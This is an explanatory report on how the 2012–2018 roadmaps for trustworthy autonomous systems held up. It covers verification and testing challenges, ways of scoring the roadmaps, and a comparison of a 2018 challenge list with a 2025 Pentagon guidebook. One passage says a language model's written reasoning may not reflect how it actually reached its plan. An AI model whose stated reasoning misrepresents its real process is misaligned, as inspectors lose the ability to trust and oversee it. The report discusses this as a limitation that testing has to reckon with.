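# How the 2010s Roadmaps for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Turned Out

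## What were the roadmaps, and what could machines do when they were written?

Between about 2012 and 2018, defence advisers, aviation engineers and AI researchers listed the problems that had to be solved before autonomous machines could be used safely. These lists appeared in committee studies, workshop reports, industry briefings and research agendas. Here, a roadmap is any document that identifies the problems a research field must solve and which of them come first. A problem in a roadmap is a bottleneck if, until it is solved, it keeps a system out of use or makes the system unsafe to use.

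Most of the groups were thinking about vehicles, such as drones, ground robots, unmanned boats and pilotless aircraft. When they wrote, engineers still programmed most such machines by hand. Within a few years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, had taken over much of machine perception. Then came large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can carry out many tasks from written instructions. Few of the groups had considered anything like them. A fair judgement of the lists therefore depends on what their terms meant and what the groups could have known when they stopped collecting evidence.

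### The terms, and a drone that must avoid other aircraft

Somebody or something has to keep a small survey drone out of the way of helicopters and light aircraft. In a crewed aircraft the pilot does this, partly by looking out of the window. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) counted "detect and avoid" among the human tasks that machines would have to take over before unmanned aircraft could fly unattended for long periods.

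An automated drone follows a fixed rule, such as descending thirty metres when a radio signal puts another aircraft within one kilometre. An autonomous drone chooses its own course of action within set limits. It might compare several escape routes, weighing each against the wind and the remaining battery, and turn left one time and climb the next. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, made the same distinction in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The board's earlier report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), used the word more loosely for any capability that people delegate to the machine, including automatic landing and flight between preset points. This affects scoring, because a success under the 2012 definition may be only automation under the 2016 one.

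A specification is a precise statement of what the drone must and must not do, such as "stay at least 150 metres from every other aircraft". Verification is checking that the drone meets the specification. Validation is checking that the specification, and the drone built to it, serve the real purpose. A drone can pass verification but fail validation. For example, it may keep its 150 metres in every trial and still be dangerous, because whoever wrote the requirement thought only of aircraft that broadcast their position, and some gliders do not.

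Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the drone. The evidence includes flight records, simulation results and proofs about parts of the software, and the argument connects it to the claim that the drone is safe enough. Certification is an authority's formal approval. As the National Research Council committee noted, an unmanned aircraft in the United States in 2014 could not enter ordinary civil airspace without a waiver or authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration.

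The same committee also used the terms "adaptive" and "nondeterministic". An adaptive system changes its response to the same input as it gains experience. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs, whether or not it learns. If a drone's makers train its camera software in the laboratory and then freeze it, the drone is not adaptive in flight, even though the software is a product of learning.

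### Hand-written rules, trained networks and language models

In conventional software, a programmer writes the procedure. The drone's program reads the distance to the nearest aircraft, compares it with a limit, and starts a turn if the distance is too small. If the drone turns the wrong way, an engineer can follow the steps until one produces a wrong value. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, observed that the algorithm's logic has traditionally served as the explanation for this kind of software. They added that growing complexity had already made that logic harder for people to follow.

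A neural network learns to tell an aircraft from a bird by example instead of following a written procedure. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The first layer receives the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the last produces a score for "aircraft". To train the network, engineers show it many images that people have labelled. A formula, the loss L, measures how far each score is from the label, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions, the network scores new images well. The result is a file of perhaps millions of numbers, none of which stands for "wing" or "too close". Haugh and colleagues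 write that "there is no procedural logic to be traced". If the drone misses a white glider against cloud, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. The usual remedy is to add pictures of white gliders and train again, which may also change how the network treats everything else.

An LLM is also a neural network, trained by the same small steps on a different task. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the original text. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on judgements about which answers are better, so that it follows instructions rather than merely continuing the text. In use, a program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If an operator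 types that the drone should keep away from the rescue helicopter until it has landed, an LLM can turn that sentence into a flight plan. But no programmer wrote a rule for "keep away" or "until", and a change of wording or a different random pick may produce a different plan. Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. That text can help an inspector, but it is also output from the same network and may not describe the calculation behind the plan.

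### The documents and their cut-off dates

Five of the ten documents in the table below come from American defence bodies. Between the two Defense Science Board reports, an official presented the Pentagon's own research plan to industry. That presentation, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), described four research areas, one of them testing, within a total autonomy research budget of $149 million for that fiscal year. A US defence workshop in August 2015 was devoted to testing. Haugh and colleagues worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that serves the Pentagon, and wrote their paper for a technical exchange between the United States and Britain.

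Researchers who worried about more capable AI wrote a separate set of agendas. Three well-known ones are *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, and *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018) by Leike and colleagues.

Britain and the European Union also had roadmaps. The British robotics strategy of 2014 was largely a plan for funding, test sites and skills, so it offers few predictions to score. The EU's robotics roadmap of the same period set goals for what robots should be able to do, which are different from bottlenecks. The 2016 review of robotics and autonomous systems from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, was closer to the American lists and included assurance and certification among its priorities.

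If the closing date for the evidence is unknown, the table gives "by" followed by the publication date, which is the latest possible closing date.

| Document | Sponsor or home | Purpose | Method | Evidence gathered until | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | US Department of Defense | Find obstacles to military autonomy and ways past them | Task force, briefings, site visits | October 2011 | July 2012 |
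| National Research Council | NASA | Set a research agenda for civil aviation | Expert committee | by 2014 | 2014 |
| Russell and colleagues | University and institute researchers | Set priorities for safe and useful AI | Authors' survey of problems | by January 2015 | January 2015 |
| Bornstein | US Department of Defense | Present research plans to industry | Briefing from a cross-service group | by March 2015 | March 2015 |
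| Defence test workshop | US defence test community | Identify problems in testing autonomy | Workshop | August 2015 | – |
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | US Department of Defense | Speed up military use of autonomy | Study group, briefings | August 2015 | June 2016 |
| Amodei and colleagues | Google, OpenAI and two universities | Name practical research problems in AI accidents | Authors' analysis | by June 2016 | June 2016 |
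| Lloyd's Register Foundation | The foundation itself | Guide research on safe robotics | Foresight review | by 2016 | 2016 |
| Haugh and colleagues | US Department of Defense | Summarise academic work on testing | Research summary | by September 2018 | September 2018 |
| Leike and colleagues | DeepMind | Propose a way to align AI agents with users | Authors' analysis | by November 2018 | November 2018 |

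These documents are public, date from 2012 to 2018, and name problems concretely enough to be checked against later events. These selection criteria favour American defence bodies, which routinely publish such studies. They leave out classified work, companies' internal plans and nearly everything in languages other than English. They probably also make forecasters look more accurate than they were, because lists whose warnings didn't come true are cited less and are harder to find.

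The lists are also not independent of one another. Bornstein opened the 2015 briefing with the recommendations of the 2012 task force, and Haugh and colleagues took their ten challenges from training materials that the Pentagon was then preparing. The same problem appearing in four defence documents should therefore count as much less than four separate predictions.

### The Defense Science Board in 2012

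The earliest report began in March 2010, when the Pentagon ordered a roadmap for realising the battlefield potential of autonomous systems "as rapidly and efficiently as possible" and told a task force to look for missed opportunities and systemic barriers. A group with those instructions will find barriers and tend to see them as delays to adoption. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory led the task force, which included members from universities, defence companies and the retired officer corps. Most of the 24 briefings listed in the report came from the armed services, defence research offices and six contractors, and none came from a university or an internet company.

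The Defense Science Board task force's main conclusion was that the military made too little use of the autonomy it already had. Automatic take-off and landing, route planning and automatic return after a lost radio link all worked, but the services used them unevenly. The task force blamed poor design, uncoordinated research and the rush to get machines into Iraq and Afghanistan before anyone had worked out how to operate them. Operators also did not trust the machines to work as intended in every situation. The task force wanted the Defense Department to stop grading machines by "levels of autonomy", because one grade for a whole vehicle hides how work is divided between the machine and people, which designers have to get right. On a single mission, a drone may navigate by itself while a person studies the video and decides how to respond.

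The task force named six areas that needed work: perception, planning, learning, interaction between people and robots, natural language, and coordination among several machines. Software could recognise well-defined objects under favourable conditions. A ground vehicle with range sensors could detect a surface ahead but could not tell a bush it might drive over from a rock that would wreck it. The task force called obstacle sensing for aerial vehicles a continuing challenge, but it also found that many solutions for helping drones sense and avoid other aircraft appeared to exist, and that the main gap was in hardening them and fitting them into existing technology and organisations. These findings are compatible if a successful demonstration is a long way from a dependable product, as the task force seems to have believed. It made a similar point about Microsoft's Kinect game sensor, which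 used vision and learning methods that had been in the scientific literature for decades before somebody paid to make them robust.

The task force wrote that machine learning generally gave better results than coding knowledge by hand, and pointed out that the leading vehicles in the Pentagon's driverless-car races had relied on it heavily. Makers of commercial unmanned vehicles still programmed them almost entirely by hand. The task force saw labelled data as the main limit, because experts had to annotate large numbers of images at great expense. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and reward, needed too many trials to be practical on real robots.

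Language understanding was much further behind. The task force knew of no unmanned vehicle that accepted instructions in ordinary language. Its examples of the commercial state of the art were Apple's Siri and Microsoft's SYNC, a voice system for controlling phones and music in cars. Such technology could handle a small vocabulary and a short set of commands. The task force's only reason for wanting more was to let a soldier direct a robot by voice, with hands and eyes free.

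Military testers were used to running a script and comparing each result with a written requirement. Autonomous software makes unscripted choices in changing surroundings, and the Defense Science Board task force doubted that anyone could list all the conditions in advance. Safety staff at test ranges also kept unmanned vehicles to a planned path. If one strayed, they often ended the test and sometimes destroyed the vehicle, which made it hard to study a machine meant to choose its own path. The task force asked for new ways to define test cases, better simulation, measures of operators' trust, and displays that show the basis of a machine's decisions. The Defense Department now has a manual on the subject, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

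As of 2012, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it went into the field. Commanders needed the machines, so the services sent prototypes to war. Inadequate test methods had not stopped anyone from using drones. The warning that testing was a bottleneck concerned the peacetime that would follow, when the ordinary purchasing rules would apply again.

### What each group could have known

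The 2012 task force finished gathering evidence in October 2011, the month Siri came to the iPhone. A year later Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The five best guesses from their deep network missed the right label for about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks were already old, but researchers now had more labelled pictures and used graphics processors to train on them. The task force had urged the department to improve the software behind existing cameras before buying new sensors, and had mentioned that graphics processors could help. It was right about where progress would come from, though it could not have known how large the improvement would be.

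The aviation committee of 2014 and the defence groups of 2015 wrote after that result, and Bornstein accordingly listed supervised learning from large collections of sample data as a near-term trend. Evidence gathering for the 2016 report ended in August 2015, but the report was not published until June 2016. The earlier date matters more because in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. A reader that summer could easily have assumed that the report took the match into account.

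In June 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network design that lets each token in a text draw directly on the others and trains efficiently on many processors at once. Nearly all later LLMs build on it. Only two documents in the table came after it, both in late 2018, when language models of this type were small research systems with little practical use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four years after the last document and eleven years after the 2012 task force stopped gathering information.

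The roadmaps' forecasts about vehicles concerned machines whose early versions were already in operation, but the roadmaps mostly made no forecasts about language models. If a problem that a committee identified in drones later appeared in chatbots, the committee deserves credit for finding something general. The absence of a chatbot-specific problem from a drone committee's list means little. Omissions from the AI safety agendas are harder to excuse, because those agendas were meant to describe the problems of advanced AI in general, whatever form it took.

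## How can a research roadmap be scored, and do the lists still hold ten years later?

A research roadmap is harder to score than a weather forecast. Anyone can check a forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow by waiting a day and looking outside. Roadmaps name a problem, explain why it is serious and call for research, but they seldom give a date by which the problem will matter or a probability that it will. A statement such as "current test methods are inadequate for autonomous systems" could be true in both 2012 and 2026 without showing whether testing deserved its place on the list.

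Most roadmaps need more work before anyone can mark them right or wrong. The US defence workshop of August 2015 was a partial exception. Its participants named eight challenge areas in testing autonomous systems and looked ahead to 2025, so a scorer at least has a date to use.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Roadmaps are meant to change what happens, so outcomes alone can't show whether their warnings were right. Suppose a committee warns in 2014 that survey drones will hit light aircraft unless somebody develops a reliable way for the drones to detect and avoid them. Research agencies fund the work, engineers succeed, and by 2024 collisions are very rare. Judged by the collision record, the warning was wrong, but it may be why collisions are so rare. It is also possible that drones and light aircraft seldom share airspace, and that the committee had little reason to worry.

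Successful remedies can make accurate warnings look alarmist. Let p be the probability that a problem arises if nobody acts, a the probability that somebody adopts the remedy, and e the probability that an adopted remedy works. If people are equally likely to adopt remedies for real and imaginary problems, the probability that the problem arises is p × (1 − a × e). With p = 0.8, a = 0.5 and e = 0.75, this is 0.5, so a committee that correctly put the danger at 80% would see only half of its warnings come true.

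| | The problem arose | The problem did not arise |
|---|---|---|
| **Remedy adopted** | Warning right, remedy too weak or too late | Unclear: prevention or false alarm |
| **Remedy not adopted** | Warning right | Warning probably wrong, at least so far |

Evidence can often help with the unclear case. If countries adopted a remedy at different times, a scorer can check whether the problem persisted in those that were slow. Prevention also takes time and money, so a problem that was eventually solved may still have held back use. If engineers needed eight years to make detect-and-avoid work, and the authorities kept unattended drones out of shared airspace in the meantime, the problem was a bottleneck for those eight years. A claim that a warning prevented the problem altogether is credible only if someone can point to a programme, rule or budget that followed from the warning.

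A warning in a roadmap can also help to cause the problem it predicts. If a roadmap warns that certification will hold back the use of autonomous systems, and this persuades an authority to demand proof that no engineer can yet supply, the warning will be part of the reason that certification holds back use.

### From a list item to a verdict

Scoring a roadmap requires restating each item as a claim that can be true or false. The 2018 list by Haugh and colleagues, for example, includes "Verification and validation of training data", which is only a topic. A checkable version names a kind of system, a period and something that an observer could find or fail to find, as in "Between 2018 and 2025, gaps or errors in training data delayed the approval of a self-driving vehicle or contributed to an accident involving one." The scorer should write this claim from the original text before looking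 up what happened, because it is easy to shape a claim around known events.

Each claim then receives one of four verdicts, once for machines that act physically and once for language-model systems:

- **Held back use.** Developers or authorities delayed, limited or refused the use of a system because of the problem. This verdict applies even if the problem also caused harm, or if somebody solved it later.
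- **Caused harm without holding back use.** People used the system anyway, and the problem led to injury, loss or other damage.
- **Arose in another form.** Similar trouble appeared, but through a different mechanism or in a different kind of system from the one that the writers described.
- **Has not arisen.** There is no good evidence that the problem occurred. If nobody built the kind of system in question, this verdict counts for little against the roadmap.

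The verdict "arose in another form" needs the most care, because a generous scorer can find a resemblance between almost any problem and almost any warning, and so make any list look accurate. In *Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation*, a presentation to a defence industry conference, Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner (2012) expected autonomous software to be hard to test because it would keep changing how it made decisions while in use. Their example was the genetic algorithm, which generates variants of a solution and keeps the better ones. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook also raises the problem of unpredictable software, but mainly for components that engineers have trained beforehand, and it describes the problems of learning during use as "not yet widespread". The verdict seems fair here, because the concern lasted but the mechanism behind it changed.

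A roadmap can identify a problem correctly but recommend a poor remedy, so the remedy gets a separate score of adopted, partly adopted or not adopted. Roske and colleagues wanted testers to work with designers from the start to draw clear boundaries inside the system between perceiving, deciding and acting, so that testers could examine each function separately. Pentagon policy now directs testers to begin while officials are still developing the requirements. Yet the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering wrote in 2025 that early involvement on traditional programmes "has often been minimal". Early involvement therefore scores "partly adopted".

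The last step is to record the problems the roadmap left out. Checking the roadmap's own items can't reveal these, so the scorer has to use other sources to compile a second list of problems that did arise.

### Precision, recall and the Brier score

Two measures from information retrieval, the study of search systems, work well for scoring a list of problems. Precision is the share of listed problems that turned out to be real, and recall is the share of real problems that were on the list.

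precision = listed problems that arose ÷ all listed problems

recall = listed problems that arose ÷ all problems that arose

Suppose a drone roadmap listed eight problems, and twelve problems arose, six of them on the list. Its precision, the share of listed problems that arose, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of problems that arose that it had listed, is 6/12, or 50%. A problem counts as having arisen if it held back use or caused harm. Whether to count problems that arose in another form is debatable, so it is fairest to calculate both scores with and without them.

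Precision and recall are each easy to inflate on their own. A committee that predicted only that some drones would crash would have perfect precision, and one that listed two hundred problems would probably have excellent recall. Broad headings such as "safety" raise both scores, because they are unlikely to be wrong on any list about machines.

Comparing headings partly measures how finely each group divided the subject, and this affects the 2015 workshop's score too. The 2025 guidebook lists thirteen challenges. If each of the workshop's eight areas matched exactly one of them, precision would be 100%, but recall could be at most 8/13, or 62%. Recall could be higher only if some areas were broad enough to cover two or more challenges. *Overcoming the Challenges in Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Ahner, Parson and colleagues, 2018) also divides the Pentagon's difficulties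 into eight, so the same limit applies to it.

Probabilities call for a different measure. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance to an event that happens, and 60% and 20% to two events that don't. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and their average is about 0.14. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

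The Brier score penalizes successful warnings when it is used to compare a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted with what happened after people did act. In the example with the remedies, the committee put each danger at 80% and half of the problems arose. Half of its squared gaps are therefore 0.04 and half are 0.64, for an average of 0.34. Although the committee was right about every danger, it would score worse than someone who answered 50% each time.

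Most of the roadmaps cannot be given a Brier score because they contain no probabilities. A scorer could convert "likely" to 70%, but the score would then reflect the scorer's choice of number. Brier scores are useful for surveys in which experts gave numerical probabilities.

### Hindsight bias

People find it hard to remember how uncertain they were about past events. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

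The main danger with old roadmaps is that readers give a vague phrase a meaning its writers never intended. The 2018 list includes "emergent behavior," which Haugh and colleagues took from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. They meant unplanned behavior that results when such a system meets complicated surroundings, and nothing in the entry concerns language or model size. A reader today may mistake it for an early warning about LLMs, because researchers later used "emergent" for abilities that appeared unexpectedly as these models grew.

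Hindsight can also be unfair to the writers, because an omission looks careless once everybody knows the answer. Setting cut-off dates for each group's evidence and writing down the checkable claim first partly protect against this bias, but they can't remove it, because anyone who scores these lists today already knows about ChatGPT.

### The ten challenges of 2018

Haugh and colleagues listed ten recurring testing challenges that autonomy creates or makes worse, and briefly explained each. The explanations let a scorer match the contents of two lists as well as their titles.

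The item called "instrumenting machine thinking" is about diagnosing failures. If a drone flies into a tree, testers need to know whether it failed to perceive the tree, reasoned badly about it or chose the wrong course of action. They also need to tell a coding error from an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data. Both require measurements from inside the software. In 2012, Roske and colleagues had similarly wanted testers to be able to separate faulty perception from faulty decisions and faulty execution. They thought perception would be only moderately hard to test, because testers can compare what a machine perceived with what was really there. That looks optimistic for deep learning, because testers can find that a network missed one glider this way without learning which others it will miss.

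Another item concerns how people will use the machine. Designers of ordinary equipment can make a reasonable guess, and the armed services work out tactics and training later. But a partly autonomous machine has assumptions about its use built into its software. Haugh and colleagues concluded that the "concept of operations" (the military term for a description of how a system will be used) had become part of the design and that testers would have to check it much earlier.

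They also pointed out that the best-known successes of machine learning had come in settings where mistakes did little harm. A weapon that picks the wrong target or an unmanned vehicle that hits an obstacle can do serious harm. They found few active research programmes on such applications, apart from self-driving cars.

For remedies, they described four lines of research:

- formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property
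- "cognitive instrumentation", which means measuring the internal states of the decision-making software
- adversarial testing, in which testers actively try to make the system fail
- run-time monitoring, which checks the system while it is in use

All four are recommended methods in the 2025 guidebook, which shows that they stayed in favour but gives very little indication of how many programmes used them.

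### Thirteen challenges in 2025

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering arranged its guidebook around two overarching challenges and thirteen specific ones. The first overarching challenge is to replace separate test phases with testing that continues throughout a system's life. The second is to test the whole cycle in which a machine observes its surroundings, builds a picture of the situation, decides and acts. The guidebook describes each specific challenge in the same format, covering its basic issues, its causes, the risks of neglecting it, the people it affects, the conditions that make it worse and the methods that may help. A large matrix connects the challenges to the methods.

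The thirteen are requirements, test infrastructure, personnel, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, ethics, data, human-autonomy teaming, black box components, mission evolution, dynamic learning, test adequacy and coverage, and integration and interoperability. A "black box" component is one whose reasoning testers cannot follow. "Mission evolution" means users find new jobs for old equipment. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. "Dynamic learning" means a system keeps learning after deployment.

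The guidebook covers only military systems that act physically. It excludes business software, decision aids that do not act physically, and commercial systems not intended for military use. A drone that used an LLM to plan its flight would fall within its scope, but an LLM that drafted advice for an officer would not. The office published a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems in February 2025. The comparison below is about machines that act physically, so it cannot be used to judge language-model systems.

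### Matching the two lists

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match, so this report uses two rules. Under the strict rule, an entry from 2018 and a challenge from 2025 match only if they have the same main subject. The lenient rule also accepts a problem that is a heading in one list and is only mentioned in passing in the other.

| Challenge in 2018 | The problem in brief | Strict match in 2025 | Additional lenient match |
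|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumenting machine thinking | Testers cannot see which part of the software's reasoning failed | Black box components | – |
| Linking system performance to autonomous behaviours | It is hard to tell which behaviours made a mission succeed | – | Integration; requirements |
| Comparing AI models to reality | The machine's internal picture may lack what the mission needs | – | – |
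| Concept of operations and training as design features | Designers must settle early how people will use the machine | – | Requirements; personnel |
| Human trust | Trust affects how a mixed team performs, so testers must measure it | Human-autonomy teaming | – |
| Elevated safety concerns and asymmetric hazard | Software takes over safety decisions, and mistakes are costly | Safety | – |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | Attackers can exploit a machine that operates itself | Exploitable vulnerabilities | – |
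| Emergent behaviour | Complicated surroundings produce unplanned behaviour | – | Black box components |
| Post-fielding changes | A learning system keeps changing after its tests | Dynamic learning | – |
| Verification and validation of training data | Data must be representative and correctly labelled | Data | – |

Precision here is the share of the ten older entries that match a newer challenge, and recall is the share of the thirteen newer challenges that match an older entry.

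| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6/10 = 60% | 6/13 = 46% |
| Lenient | 9/10 = 90% | 9/13 = 69% |
| Lenient, with the two overarching challenges added | 10/10 = 100% | 11/15 = 73% |

Every item on the 2018 list was still current seven years later, but the list missed more than half of the challenges of 2025. A comparison of the same two documents can therefore support either praise or criticism of the 2018 list, depending on which result is reported.

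Several of the scoring decisions could have gone the other way. "Comparing AI models to reality" has no match among the thirteen because the guidebook deals with a machine's model of the world under its second overarching challenge. A more generous scorer might match it to a line under black box components about machine learning models that do not suit their task. "Personnel" counts as a lenient match only because of half a sentence in the entry on concepts of operations. The match on data is less complete than it looks, because the guidebook lists sixteen data issues and the 2018 entry covers perhaps four of them. It does not mention suppliers that refuse to share data with government testers, or foreign armed forces that conceal how they would fight.

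Statisticians often measure disagreement between scorers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one scorer applied the strict rule to the ten older entries and another applied the lenient rule. They would agree on seven of the ten, six as matches and one as a failure to match. The strict scorer accepts 60% of entries and the lenient one 90%, so they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of them. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Most of the 70% agreement is expected by chance because both scorers accept more entries than they reject. With only ten entries, kappa is also very imprecise.

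Four of the thirteen challenges have no counterpart in the older list under either rule: test infrastructure, ethics, mission evolution, and test adequacy and coverage. The Pentagon published five ethical principles for AI, and a May 2021 memorandum directed how to put them into practice. Testers in 2025 had to deal with those principles, so the ethics heading may reflect new policy more than a problem overlooked in 2018.

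Coverage, the problem of testing a system across the enormous number of conditions it might meet, is a stranger omission from the ten entries of 2018. Roske and colleagues had already called in 2012 for ways to test decision-making software across a "vast scope" of conditions and sequences of conditions, and the subject is back in 2025. Haugh and colleagues did know about it, since they wrote elsewhere in their paper that good overall performance in a limited set of test scenarios would generally not be enough to validate a machine's decisions. A scorer who read only the ten entries would record a complete miss, so it makes sense to read the body of a roadmap before concluding that its writers overlooked something.

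The warnings do not seem to have led the Pentagon to solve the problems of 2018. If they had, at least some of those problems should have dropped out by 2025. Even the entries without a strict match still appear somewhere in the guidebook, and nothing there suggests that testers have dealt with them.

### Did the list last because institutions copy one another?

The two lists may agree because the problems are real and remain unsolved. They may also agree because officials who need a new list reuse an existing one. Haugh and colleagues took their own ten challenges from Pentagon training materials. The office behind the guidebook also sponsored the workshops on testing autonomous systems in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Haugh and colleagues worked, has carried out a project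 on the same subject for the Pentagon's developmental test officials. This community is fairly small, and many of its members have probably read the same training materials.

The guidebook's references show only part of the connection. They include a May 2015 Pentagon research investment strategy for testing autonomous systems and the report of the 2022 workshop, but not the 2015 workshop report or the paper by Haugh and colleagues. According to the guidebook, its list of challenges came from research and from collaboration with many experts, and other lists overlap with it.

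The wording of the two documents suggests a closer relationship than their references do. Both use "exploitable vulnerabilities" as a heading and "cognitive instrumentation" as a term. In 2018 Haugh and colleagues warned that software could take many everyday safety choices away from a machine's operators, writing of "decisions underlying routine safety" and of operators' "hands (and minds)". The guidebook's section on safety has the same phrase about decisions, followed by "out of the hands and minds of operators". Two groups are unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently. The guidebook may draw on the 2018 paper, or both may draw on the same training materials, so the missing citation is not evidence that the two were written independently.

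If a later list copies from an earlier one, their agreement is weaker evidence that a problem is real, but it is still some evidence. Suppose a problem on the first list has a 50% chance of still being real, and a real problem has a 90% chance of staying on the list. If officials copy freely, a problem that never mattered might have a 70% chance of staying too. Finding the problem on the later list would then raise the probability that it is real only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. If the second group had started from nothing, a problem that never mattered might have had only a 20% chance of appearing, and the probability would rise to 82%. These percentages are invented, but the Pentagon's lists are surely closer to the case with free copying.

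Some evidence suggests that the new list was not merely copied from the old one. It added headings for ethics and coverage, and expanded one paragraph on training data into sixteen issues. The guidebook also reports that participants in the 2022 workshop rated safety the most critical challenge, which is a reason to think it belongs on the list. But the same office sponsored the workshop, and if participants had learned the subject from its courses and earlier reports, their answers may partly have repeated the old list.

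The guidebook records few things that actually went wrong. For each of the thirteen challenges, it describes what neglect "may result in", such as delays, injuries or deficient systems, but these are still predictions, much like those of 2018. The comparison can therefore show how long a list lasts, but not that any item on it deserved one of the first two verdicts. Establishing that requires evidence from people who did not draw up the lists and who kept records for other reasons, such as accident investigators, certification authorities, courts and companies that had to recall their vehicles.

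## Did experts expect capabilities and safeguards to arrive in the right order?

In 2016, a Defense Science Board study group sorted 42 features of autonomous systems as "available today", "likely available near term" or "may be available long term". The near-term group included transparent decision logic, provably correct emergent behaviour and calibrated trust, which are safeguards, meaning features that help people check, predict or control a machine. The long-term group included scene understanding, skills transfer, inference and general-purpose reasoning, which are capabilities. The forecast therefore implied that these safeguards would arrive before machines could reason about unfamiliar problems.

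### Scoring the 2016 table

The board gave no years for "near term" or "long term", so a scorer can check whether the items arrived in the forecast order but not how late any of them was. The items are features rather than bottlenecks, so the four verdicts don't suit them. In the table below, "yes" means systems in everyday use had the feature by 2026, "partly" means they had it only for some tasks or places, or only in prototypes, and "no" means they lacked it. A dash means the feature does not apply. The scores are judgements about systems that depend on trained neural networks, because engineers could already follow the logic of most hand-written programs in 2016.

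| Feature | Forecast | Kind | Machines that act physically | Language-model systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human senses, such as sight and smell | Near term | Capability | Partly | Partly |
| Perception combined with motor skills | Near term | Capability | Partly | – |
| Anomaly recognition | Near term | Capability | Partly | Partly |
| Generating and discarding options | Near term | Capability | Yes | Yes |
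| Command and control of many units | Near term | Capability | Partly | Yes |
| Learning by doing or watching | Near term | Capability | Yes | Yes |
| Obstacle avoidance | Near term | Capability | Yes | – |
| Agility and dexterity | Near term | Capability | Partly | – |
| Natural language processing | Near term | Capability | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit, testable knowledge representation | Near term | Safeguard | Partly | No |
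| Transparent decision logic | Near term | Safeguard | No | No |
| Observability and directability | Near term | Safeguard | Partly | Partly |
| Provably correct emergent behaviour | Near term | Safeguard | No | No |
| Trustworthiness and calibrated trust in defined conditions | Near term | Safeguard | Partly | No |
| High-fidelity touch | Long term | Capability | Partly | – |
| Scene understanding | Long term | Capability | Partly | Partly |
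| Abstraction and skills transfer | Long term | Capability | Partly | Yes |
| Inference | Long term | Capability | Partly | Yes |
| General-purpose reasoning | Long term | Capability | Partly | Yes |
| Navigation in dense, changing surroundings | Long term | Capability | Partly | – |
| Control of many joints at once | Long term | Capability | Partly | – |
| Understanding intent | Long term | Capability | Partly | Yes |
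| Fully adaptive coordination | Long term | Capability | No | No |
| Shared mental models and mutual predictability | Long term | Safeguard | No | No |

Six other forecasts are too vague to score: social and behavioural models, culturally informed and values-based reasoning, goal definition, empathy, judgement and intuition, and implicit communication. A language model can write a kind reply to a grieving user, but the board did not say whether that would count as empathy. "Inference" is nearly as vague. Expert systems already drew inferences from hand-written rules in the 1970s, so in the table the term covers only inference about subjects for which nobody wrote rules. The remaining twelve of the 42 features, such as route planning and rule-based decisions, were already available in 2016.

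Language models provide most of the evidence that the order was wrong. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that leading models now score above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,000 questions in more than a dozen disciplines. The same models write software and follow loosely worded requests, abilities that fit any ordinary definition of skills transfer and general-purpose reasoning.

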